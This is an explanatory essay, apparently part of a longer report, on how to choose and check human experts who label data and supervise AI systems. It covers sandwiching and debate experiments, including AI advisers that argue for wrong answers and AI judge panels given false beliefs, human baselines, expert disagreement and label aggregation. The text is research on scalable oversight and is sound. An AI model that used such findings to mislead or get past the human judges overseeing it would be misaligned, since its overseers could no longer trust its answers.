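Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY, a reading test, with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and then a different 100 alone. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

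On each of the two tasks, one person working alone did far better than the other four, and Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The four others, alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The excluded person, alone | 84% | 89% |
| All five, alone | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| The model's best score alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| The four others, with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

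The third row is calculated from the first two. For MMLU, it is (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6. Including the excluded people raises the unaided baseline by 5.4 points on MMLU and 8.1 on QuALITY.

It is harder to calculate how the exclusions changed the assistant's measured benefit, because Bowman and colleagues don't report the excluded people's scores with its help. If the assistant made no difference to them, including them lowers the average benefit from 18.2 to 14.6 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 22.6 on QuALITY. Their scores could hardly have cancelled out the benefit. On MMLU, the excluded person would have had to drop from 84% without the assistant to 11% with it, when guessing gives 25%. So the finding that the assistant helped these participants on average doesn't depend on the exclusions.

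Excluding the two participants seems sound, because both beat the model's best score and so could not stand in for people who know less than it does. Luck can't explain their scores, since chance typically moves a score on 100 questions by only about five points. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one participant was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, skills that a publication list is unlikely to show.

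However, they made the decision after seeing the scores, and it removed the two people with the least room to improve. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help. The exclusions are reasonable for testing whether an assistant helps people who lack the knowledge, but misleading for measuring how much it helps the kind of people one gets by hiring this way, since one in five on each task was better than the model. A better design would have tested everyone on separate questions first, with a cut-off chosen in advance, and reported the results with and without the exclusions.

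### What the remaining participants knew

The four people left on each task weren't ignorant either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suspect that the MMLU participants partly relied on answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the assistant's answer otherwise. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer, compared with 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since people may talk for longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

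A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the MMLU questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then means:

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.572, so k = 0.43

The model was right 57.2% of the time when asked directly, by coincidence the same as the unaided people. If the person accepts its answer to every question they don't know, the combined score is:

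0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people and models often find the same questions hard, and the participants did cross-examine the assistant. Still, a team can score much higher than either member alone without the person detecting any of the model's mistakes. Such a gain wouldn't help a person oversee a model that already knows everything the person knows.

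Recchia and colleagues then tried questions on which people would have less to contribute. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They had planned to exclude anyone with professional experience in law or medicine or any experience of Lojban, but too few of the people they had screened came back, so they dropped the requirement. They could still check participants' knowledge more directly, because everyone answered each question alone before talking to the model. These first answers were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the model's help, participants reached 71%, below the 75% that the model scored alone. The experiment also differed from Bowman and colleagues' in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier participants' own knowledge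 had contributed much to their scores.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also measured what people knew before the experiment began. They studied debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Their 507 human judges came from a recruitment website and considered claims about subjects such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. In the main debate condition, 41.3% of judges chose the right answer before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

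Without the first measurement, we couldn't tell whether the 57.6% came from the debate or from people who already knew the answer. In that measurement, the debate group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may only reflect an unlucky start. But the false claims were written to be plausible, so they may have misled people.

Other recent work infers the gap by comparing groups. Like similar studies, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared two separate groups, one checking facts unaided and the other with an AI assistant. The unaided group provides a baseline but doesn't show what any assisted person already knew, so the groups have to be similar. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the sandwich design for software and measures how close a non-expert's results come to those of expert supervision. It therefore depends on the researchers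 correctly identifying who is an expert and who isn't.

### Hiding the information instead

Researchers can avoid guessing at people's backgrounds by creating the gap in knowledge themselves. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using science-fiction stories from QuALITY. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story that the software had confirmed were genuine.

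The 19 participants served as both judges and debaters, so the same person could be an expert on one story and a non-expert on the next. The researchers could also check that judges knew less than debaters. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before the arguments began. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

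The gap had to survive the debate, because with enough quotations the judge would have read the whole story. Michael and colleagues therefore limited the length of quotations and charged judges for extra rounds:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who gives the right answer 80% would need another round to raise this to about 83% just to break even.

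*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also withheld the stories, this time from 30 human judges of debates between AI models. It used earlier readers' scores as the expert standard and did not test human judges who had read the stories.

These designs remove most doubt about who knows the answer, but their judges lack information rather than expertise. A judge can understand the right paragraph of a story at once, while someone without medical training may read the right paragraph of a pathology report and still not know the tumour's stage. Real disputes also rarely come with a tool that verifies that quotations are genuine. A method that works well for judges who lack only information could therefore fail for those who lack training.

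The choice of design seems to affect the results. According to Carro and colleagues' account of earlier work, debates helped judges who couldn't see the source text, but when no information was hidden, debates did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their judges because they wanted the gap to reflect a broad difference in capability, not only access to information. With human judges, they relied on the judges' unfamiliarity with the subjects. That is more realistic, but they had to write their own answer key, which no specialists checked. One of the general beliefs it marks as false is that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs. A tissue engineer who takes "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney might well agree with that belief, and the experiment would then count a specialist as mistaken.

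### Human baselines

Poor matching also distorts human baselines, the scores that developers compare with a model's score. Suppose a developer hires ten experts. Six are qualified for the questions and score 80%, while four come from neighbouring fields and score 40%. The "expert" baseline is then 64%. A model that scores 70% appears to beat the experts, although it scores ten points lower than the six who are qualified.

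GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, matched people to questions by field of study. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field scored 65%. Non-experts with similar training in other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. But a doctorate in chemistry covers only a small part of chemistry, so some of the experts' errors may reflect a poor match between person and question. Others were clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, and discounting these raises their score to 74%.

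The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) matched people to questions more narrowly, giving virologists questions tailored to their specialities. The virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with access to the web. The scoring partly explains this, because each question lists several statements and a person gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. Someone with an independent 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly has only a 24% chance of getting all five right. A low expert score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts were badly chosen or knew little.

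In a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that such baselines are generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. The paper includes a checklist for reporting baselines. Without details of who took part and how they were chosen, a reader can't tell whether a model beat the qualified people or only an average lowered by unqualified participants.

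### When experts disagree

Some tasks have no answer key, so researchers use experts' opinions as the standard. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. For each group of three proposals, four of them scored the proposals individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

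Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all | 53% | 370 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 76 |
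| After discussion, all | 49% | 353 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 65 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Experience alone did not make the researchers agree, and neither did discussion. Agreement rose clearly only for the preferences they still held strongly after talking, which were less than a fifth of the total. The 68% figure comes from only 58 pairs of proposals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. One researcher supplied 30 of those pairs, and that person's own agreement rate rose only from 59% to 62%.

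Partners persuading each other probably doesn't fully explain the rise, since the comparison was always with the other pair. Discussion could also fix some mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty or feasibility should count. These percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the disagreements into categories.

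Does agreement show that the researchers were right? Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers agree on a share a of the pairs. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = (share of pairs on which both are right) + (1 − a) / 2

The first term can be anything from 0 to a, so accuracy lies between (1 − a) / 2 and (1 + a) / 2. At 53% agreement, accuracy can't be higher than 76.5%. At 68%, it can be as high as 84%, but also as low as 16% if the two have the same mistaken ideas. If their mistakes were independent and both were right equally often, and more than half the time, 68% agreement would mean that each was right 80% of the time. Ten researchers recruited through two organisations have probably read much of the same work, so they may well share some mistakes.

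Low agreement is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right. The confidence filter doesn't establish that they are right either, because reputation and self-ratings only weakly predicted accuracy in the earlier studies of forecasting.

Baig and colleagues turned the clearest preferences into a test of 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers score 77%, and the best model they tested, Fable 5, scored 60%. The 77% is again a rate of agreement, on pairs chosen because one researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it. The test can show whether a model predicts researchers' opinions, but a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

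Unreliable judges can also hide a real difference, because if they choose almost at random, any two systems will look equally good. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without confidence ratings or discussion. Each kind won about half the time. The judges also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split doesn't show that the AI was as good as the people. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

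### When the majority is wrong

Developers often give an item to several annotators and keep the majority's answer, which can discard the answer of the only person who knows the subject. Suppose Paul, the battery engineer, and two people who have never worked with batteries judge 100 answers as right or wrong. The other two share the same misconceptions and misjudge the same 30 answers, while Paul misjudges only 5% of answers, whether right or wrong. Because the other two always agree, they always form the majority, and 30 of the final labels are wrong.

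If a developer then checks each annotator against the majority, the other two match it every time, while Paul matches it only 68% of the time (0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30). Paul looks like the worst of the three and may lose the job. A model trained on the labels also learns the shared misconceptions. Michael and colleagues warn that if annotators can't tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model only to sound truthful.

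This example is an argument rather than a finding about human annotators, and the nearest demonstration uses AI judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of one model, telling some copies to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three, a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time. Minority judges given the correct belief abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted a correct answer 18% of the time, but this difference could be due to chance. Discussion barely changed the accuracy of human judges, which was 63% before and 62% after.

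A panel can also be unanimous and wrong. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the other four annotators add false confidence but no accuracy. Five battery researchers chosen by their publications could all make the same mistakes if none had worked in a factory, and their agreement would make that lack of experience hard to notice.

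There is some evidence for this among AI judges, but apparently none for panels of people chosen by publication record. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they increased panels from three copies of a model to seven. In seven-judge panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of identical copies fell from 51% to 48%. The other models in the mixed panels were more accurate from the start, so diversity may not fully explain the difference.

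### Experts outside their fields

The label "expert-checked" can mislead readers about a piece of work even when the people who checked it are experts. In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) present an AI system that writes surveys of academic literature. They tested it on 30 topics, of which 21 were in computer science and the other nine included the search for new battery materials. The main text reports that three "domain experts" ranked the surveys without knowing which system had written them. These experts preferred the new system to a simpler one on 27 of the 30 topics.

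According to an appendix, the three "domain experts" were two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, with experience in language technology, related areas of AI and assessing academic surveys. Xu and colleagues state that they did not recruit a specialist for every topic or ask the evaluators to verify every technical claim. They add that specialists must check a survey before anyone submits it for publication. Few papers are this candid about their evaluators, and these details help readers judge what conclusions the rankings can support.

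Nothing in the rankings showed that the evaluators were judging topics outside their field. All three preferred the new system on all nine topics outside computer science. On the computer science topics, they agreed about the same two systems in 20 of 21 cases. They could probably see many of the differences without knowing the subject, since the new system's surveys included figures and the simpler system's mostly lacked them. The rankings may well be right about organisation and completeness, but nobody with known expertise in batteries had confirmed the survey's claims about battery materials.

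## When is it reasonable to exclude people with no record, and what are the alternatives?

A developer can reasonably exclude people with no record if it already has enough annotators it knows are qualified and a wrong label could do serious harm. Suppose it needs three people to check the dosages in 200 medical answers, and ten pharmacologists who have published on those drugs are available. Adding a candidate with no record would help almost nothing even if that person were qualified, and an unqualified one might approve a dangerous dose. The choice is harder when few people are known to be qualified, or when those people all lack the same experience. For example, academics who study batteries may never have seen a production line.

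### Whom to use

Let p be the chance that a person is qualified for the task. The benefit is how much a qualified person would improve the work, compared with what the developer would otherwise do. The harm is how much an unqualified person would damage it. Admitting someone helps on average if:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

which is the same as

p > harm / (benefit + harm)

In the pool of 1,000 people from the fifth section, 120 of the 920 unmarked people were qualified, so p is about 0.13 for an unmarked person picked at random. If the harm is half the benefit, p has to exceed one-third to justify admitting someone, so the developer should leave this person out. The developer should admit them only if the harm is less than about 15% of the benefit (0.13 / 0.87). In the dosage example, the benefit is close to zero, so almost nobody new is worth admitting.

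But 0.13 is an average over very different people. Someone like Paul, who spent nine years testing batteries in the cold, might have a p of 0.8 for a question about cold-weather battery testing, and the developer could use him without a test. The p in the rule should reflect everything the developer knows about a person, including jobs and training.

The harm an unqualified annotator can do also depends on whether someone checks the answers. If a person known to be qualified checks each label before anyone uses it, an unqualified annotator wastes some time and money but does little other damage. A developer can therefore start people with no record on checked work and keep them off questions about dosages when nobody will check the answers.

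This rule is for choosing whom to use, not for recording who is qualified. The developer learned nothing about the many people it turned away from the dosage job. If it records them as unqualified, whoever staffs a later project with lower stakes or fewer available specialists will not find them.

### What a test adds

Suppose the developer has a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that 90% of qualified people pass, and 90% specificity, meaning that 90% of unqualified people fail. The chance that someone who passes is qualified is:

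p after a pass = (0.9 × p) / (0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

The table applies this to the 920 unmarked people, with a second test for those who pass the first.

| Group | Qualified | Unqualified | Chance that a member is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone unmarked | 120 | 800 | 13% |
| Passed one test | 108 | 80 | 57% |
| Passed two tests | 97 | 8 | 92% |

If the harm is half the benefit, one pass is enough. If the harm is ten times the benefit, p must exceed 0.91, so the developer needs two passes.

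The 92% figure holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If both tests reward people for knowing the vocabulary, someone who bluffed through one will probably bluff through the other. In the extreme case where everyone who passes one test also passes the other, p stays at 57%.

Failing a good test is also evidence that someone is unqualified. Of the 732 people who fail the first test, only 12 (less than 2%) are qualified. But the test has to suit the people taking it. If academics write the questions and only 60% of qualified practitioners pass, a practitioner who fails still has about a 6% chance of being qualified.

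### Writing a test when few people know the answers

A test this accurate might need 20 yes-or-no items. If qualified people judge 85% of them correctly and unqualified people 60%, a pass mark of 15 gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 87%. Two such tests need 40 items with settled answers. At nearly €90 an item, the rate in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study, the answer key would cost about €3,600 for one narrow subject, before the developer paid anyone to take the tests. Testing all 920 people and retesting the 188 who pass would take 1,108 tests to find 97 qualified people.

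The developer can test far fewer people by first asking applicants about their work. If half the applicants who have worked in a battery laboratory are qualified, one who passes a single test has a 90% chance of being qualified, and the developer can test a few dozen people instead of hundreds.

The developer still needs someone to decide which answers are correct. In the trial reviews described in the fourth section, the papers' authors helped to grade the reviews, since they knew the technical details best. Stelmakh and colleagues used only papers that had no public reviews, so nobody could copy an existing one. Of the 187 people who received a paper, 186 had said they were willing or eager to review it, so the test measured them on work they thought they could do. The test also helped several authors, who said the reviews had found errors in their papers or suggested improvements.

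For some subjects, the developer can check applicants' answers against facts instead of experts' opinions. A car maker could ask applicants to predict the results of battery experiments that it has run but not published, much as Burgman and colleagues used unpublished data to test scientists. Unpublished results also make cheating harder. Applicants who take a test at home can ask a chatbot, so a test of public knowledge may measure the chatbot's knowledge instead of the applicant's.

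### Letting people decline items

An annotator who does well on a good test may still be unable to judge some items, so the developer can instead let annotators decline items they don't think they can judge. Suppose Amina, the cardiologist, knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If she has to answer all of them, she guesses on the other 40 and gets about 80 right, but the developer can't tell which answers were guesses. If she declines those 40, the developer has 60 correct answers and can send the remaining questions to someone else.

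This works only if declining doesn't cost her much. An annotator who earns €1 for every answer and nothing for declining has a reason to guess. Suppose instead that the developer pays €1 for a right answer, deducts €1 for a wrong one, and pays €0.50 for declining. If q is her chance of being right, she earns more on average by answering only when:

q − (1 − q) > 0.5, so q > 0.75

The developer can raise or lower this threshold by changing the payments. The developer also needs some items with settled answers to calculate the deductions, and a limit on paid refusals so that annotators can't keep earning money by declining every item.

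In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) let annotators choose the papers they worked on. Fifteen graduate students judged whether criticisms and questions in peer reviews rested on mistakes about the paper under review. They formed five groups of three by research interest, and each group picked eight papers relevant to all three members. When the students checked a premise of an argument, they also recorded whether they had relied on the paper, on other papers it cited, or on their own knowledge. A developer could use such notes to find the labels that depend most on an annotator's expertise. The work took 244 hours in total for 657 criticisms and questions. The study shows that this arrangement is practical, but not that choosing the papers made the judgements more accurate.

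Self-assessment was a poor guide to differences between people in Burgman and colleagues' workshops and in Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment, but the AI safety researchers in TASTE agreed more often about the preferences they still felt sure of after discussion. Self-ratings are therefore probably more useful for deciding which items to give a person than for choosing between people.

### Estimating accuracy from overlapping answers

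If several people answer the same items, a developer can estimate each person's accuracy without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Like the model in the seventh section that learned from radiologists' labels, the method alternates between estimating the true labels and each annotator's accuracy. It usually starts from the majority's answers, then gives more weight to annotators who seem accurate.

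In the simplest version, with two equally common labels, each annotator has a single accuracy, a. A judgment of "correct" multiplies the odds that the item is correct by a / (1 − a), and a judgment of "incorrect" divides them by the same amount. Suppose Paul is right 95% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. If Paul calls an answer incorrect and both colleagues call it correct, the odds that it is incorrect are 19 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 8.4 to 1, so this method labels it incorrect, while a majority vote would label it correct.

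The full method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. The matrix can represent someone who recognises good code but also accepts plausible bad code, like many of the annotators in Yan and colleagues' coding benchmark.

A developer can use publications without excluding anyone. The method in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) includes a prior for each worker, an estimate of their reliability before they answer anything. A developer could count Ines's paper on cold batteries as if she had already judged ten items and got eight right. Paul might start with three right out of five. If each then judges 40 items, and the software estimates that Ines got 30 right and Paul 36, their estimates become 38/50, or 76%, and 39/45, or 87%. The record counts for less as the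 answers accumulate.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert annotators and seven mediocre ones. With three annotators per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% of the labels, and a majority vote recovered 85.4%. When annotators' error rates depended on the true label, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%.

The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another among items with the same true label, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. The example of a mistaken majority in the eighth section breaks this assumption, because Paul's two colleagues made the same 30 mistakes in 100 answers. If the software starts from the majority vote, it estimates that they are always right and that Paul is much less accurate.

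Better starting estimates don't fix this. The table shows the results when the simple version of the method starts with everyone's true accuracy.

| Estimated accuracy | Paul | Each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 70% |
| After one round | 92% | 74% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 81% |
| After three rounds | 76% | 91% |
| In the end | 68% | 100% |

The colleagues always agree, and the software counts this as two independent confirmations, so it gradually lowers its estimate of Paul's accuracy. The developer could hold the starting estimates fixed, but then the software couldn't use the answers to update its estimates of who is accurate.

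Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes matter for AI judges. Nine language models from seven developers labelled how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The following formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth only about 2.2 votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, although independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority, at 70.7%. On three other datasets it ranged from 0.1 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9%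 of the time.

People may share fewer mistakes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth about four to six independent votes. But the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show how often particular people make the same mistakes. It also concerns ordinary sentences, not specialist questions.

Newer methods try to allow for shared mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the dependence between judges instead of assuming there is none. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgements come in. Both methods are for AI judges. With human annotators, a developer can get more direct evidence by including some items with settled answers. Paul would be right on those items far more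 often than his colleagues.

### Open calls

None of these methods helps if people like Paul never hear about the work. To find knowledgeable people, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014), in *Quizz*, advertised short online quizzes on eight subjects, including disease symptoms and film directors. Anyone could take part, unpaid and without listing qualifications. Questions with known answers measured how much each person knew. For the other questions, the system worked out the likely answer from the responses of people who had done well.

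The system also reported the value of each person's contribution to the advertising network, which could then show the adverts to similar people. It measured value by information. For a question with two options and a person who is right with probability q, each answer is worth:

information in bits = 1 + q × log₂(q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

An annotator who guesses contributes no information. One who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.03 bits per answer, and one who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much.

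Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich had expected that finding willing people with medical knowledge through adverts would be impossible. The advertising network found them by showing the adverts on health websites such as Mayo Clinic's, whose readers often know a lot about illness, though most are not medical professionals. A search of publications would have missed nearly all of the people it found.

To measure the effect of targeting, the team ran two campaigns for the same quiz with the same budget. One used keywords about the subject and sent feedback to the network, while the other used general keywords and sent no feedback. They attracted similar numbers of visitors, but the targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers and the other produced 279. Each answer from the targeted campaign contained about 20% more information, so most of the campaign's advantage came from finding people willing to answer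 many questions.

The study also offers indirect evidence about abstention. Unpaid people who did badly tended to leave after a few questions, while those who did well stayed. The team then hired workers through two online marketplaces, paying some by the question and others by the hour, with a bonus for good results. Most did barely better than guessing, but they kept going. Payment probably explains why they stayed, but not necessarily why they knew less, because the team had not used targeted adverts to find them.

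Answering quiz questions about symptoms is much easier than judging a treatment plan, and few specialists will do hours of difficult grading for free. A developer could still use an open call to find promising people, then test and pay them. The method also depends on experts gathering somewhere an advert can reach. A quiz matching artists to songs cost $0.54 in advertising for each answer at 99% confidence, compared with an average of $0.16, because few people know the songs of every genre. Car makers' battery engineers may be equally hard to reach through public websites, but a trade association could forward an invitation.

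### A journal that lets reviewers volunteer

Quorum, an information technology journal that opened in September 2026, combines matching with an open call. Scholars earn a credit for reviewing a paper and spend one to submit their own, according to its founder in *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026). They list their subject areas and keywords themselves, so someone who has never published on a subject can still be matched with a paper about it.

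The software first invites only people who share the paper's subject area or an exact keyword. If it hasn't found three reviewers within seven days, it also invites people in related areas and tells them they are a broader match. It lists the paper anonymously on a page where scholars can volunteer, and emails up to 25 of them.

Ozer simulated two years of the journal. In a small community that grew to about 60 members, 48.8% of papers still lacked a full set of reviewers after 60 days if the search never widened, compared with 4.6% if it did. Widening the search also raised the share of members who wrote at least one review from 66% to 95%. Strict matching can therefore leave papers waiting for reviewers even when willing members are available.

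These figures depend on assumptions about how often people accept and volunteer, because the journal was too new to have data. The simulation also can't show whether the wider search finds good reviewers, because it gives every reviewer's judgement the same amount of random error. It therefore assumes that a volunteer from a neighbouring field is as accurate as a specialist.

When a reviewer declines a paper as outside their expertise, Quorum ranks them lower for the paper's area afterwards, which works against the rest of its design. Suppose Kai, the statistician, lists medical trials as an area and declines a paper that depends mostly on how the liver breaks down a drug. He is right that he can't review that paper, but he now ranks lower for trials whose statistics he could check better than any other reviewer. Reviewers who notice the rule may start accepting papers they should decline.

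Quorum is more lenient when people don't respond. Someone who lets three invitations in a row expire gets no more for 30 days, but can end the pause with one click. Refusals could be handled the same way, with a note about the particular paper and a question about whether the reviewer wants fewer like it.

### Assigning some work at random

Random assignment can break the feedback loop described in the fifth section, as long as everyone of interest has some chance of getting an item. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used data from a workshop and a large AI conference that had already randomised their assignments to make collusion harder. Organisers had capped each reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper at about one-half, so that dishonest reviewers could not count on getting a friend's paper.

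The data can then be used to estimate how a different assignment rule would have performed. Each result gets a weight:

weight = chance of this assignment under the new rule / chance under the rule actually used

Suppose a developer gives 90% of 1,000 items to known-qualified people and 10%, chosen at random, to people whose qualification is unknown. The known-qualified people judge 90% correctly and the others 70%. To estimate what would happen if each group got half the items, the developer gives the first group's results a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 and the second group's a weight of 0.5 / 0.1:

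(900 × 0.9 × 0.556 + 100 × 0.7 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.80

The estimated accuracy is 80%, although the developer never tried the equal split.

If unknown people had received no items, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The developer could then only say that the equal split's accuracy lies between 45%, if unknown people got everything wrong, and 95%, if they got everything right. Saveski and colleagues narrow such ranges with extra assumptions, for example that a reviewer who scores at least as high on every matching measure will do at least as well. But this assumption was false in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the comparisons they could check against reviewers' self-rated expertise. For someone like Paul, it would also assume what the developer wants to find out, because he has no publications to score.

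Saveski and colleagues found that randomising reduced quality very little, but they measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise on the papers they received, not by the accuracy of their reviews. At the workshop, giving more weight to the similarity between papers and less to reviewers' stated preferences would have improved quality. The conferences randomised among people they had already accepted as reviewers, so giving items to random people with a 13% chance of being qualified could reduce quality much more.

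Instead of excluding people with no record, a developer can test them first, or have both someone with no record and someone known to be qualified judge some randomly chosen items. With the second method, the official label comes from the person known to be qualified, and the developer pays only for the extra answer. The developer should get a third opinion when the two disagree, since the person with the record may be the one who is wrong.

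### Recording what is known

A single "qualified" field would leave out the evidence that all these methods produce. A better record assigns one of three values to each person for each task, and includes the evidence and its date. The entries below are invented, and all concern questions about batteries in the cold.

| Person | Status | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Qualified | Wrote a paper on the subject and confirmed that she did the chemistry | 2 November 2026 |
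| Paul | Unknown | Search found no papers or patents | 2 November 2026 |
| Paul | Qualified | Passed two tests with different questions, 18/20 and 17/20 | 20 November 2026 |
| Tom | Not qualified | Failed two tests with different questions, 9/20 and 11/20 | 20 November 2026 |
| Kai | Unknown | Declined one question about electrolytes | 23 November 2026 |

A single refusal leaves the status at "unknown", as an empty search does. Tom's "not qualified" status applies only to this task, so he may still be qualified to judge questions about charging stations.

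The date matters because people learn and forget, and fields change. If Tom spends the next two years in a battery laboratory, the developer should test him again. Keeping Paul's earlier entry is also useful because it shows that the search missed someone who later passed. With enough such cases, the developer can estimate how many qualified people its searches miss.

The decision to use someone belongs in a separate field from their status. For the dosage job, an entry might read "status: unknown; not invited, enough pharmacologists available". Software that learns from the records should use only the status and treat "unknown" as a missing value rather than zero.
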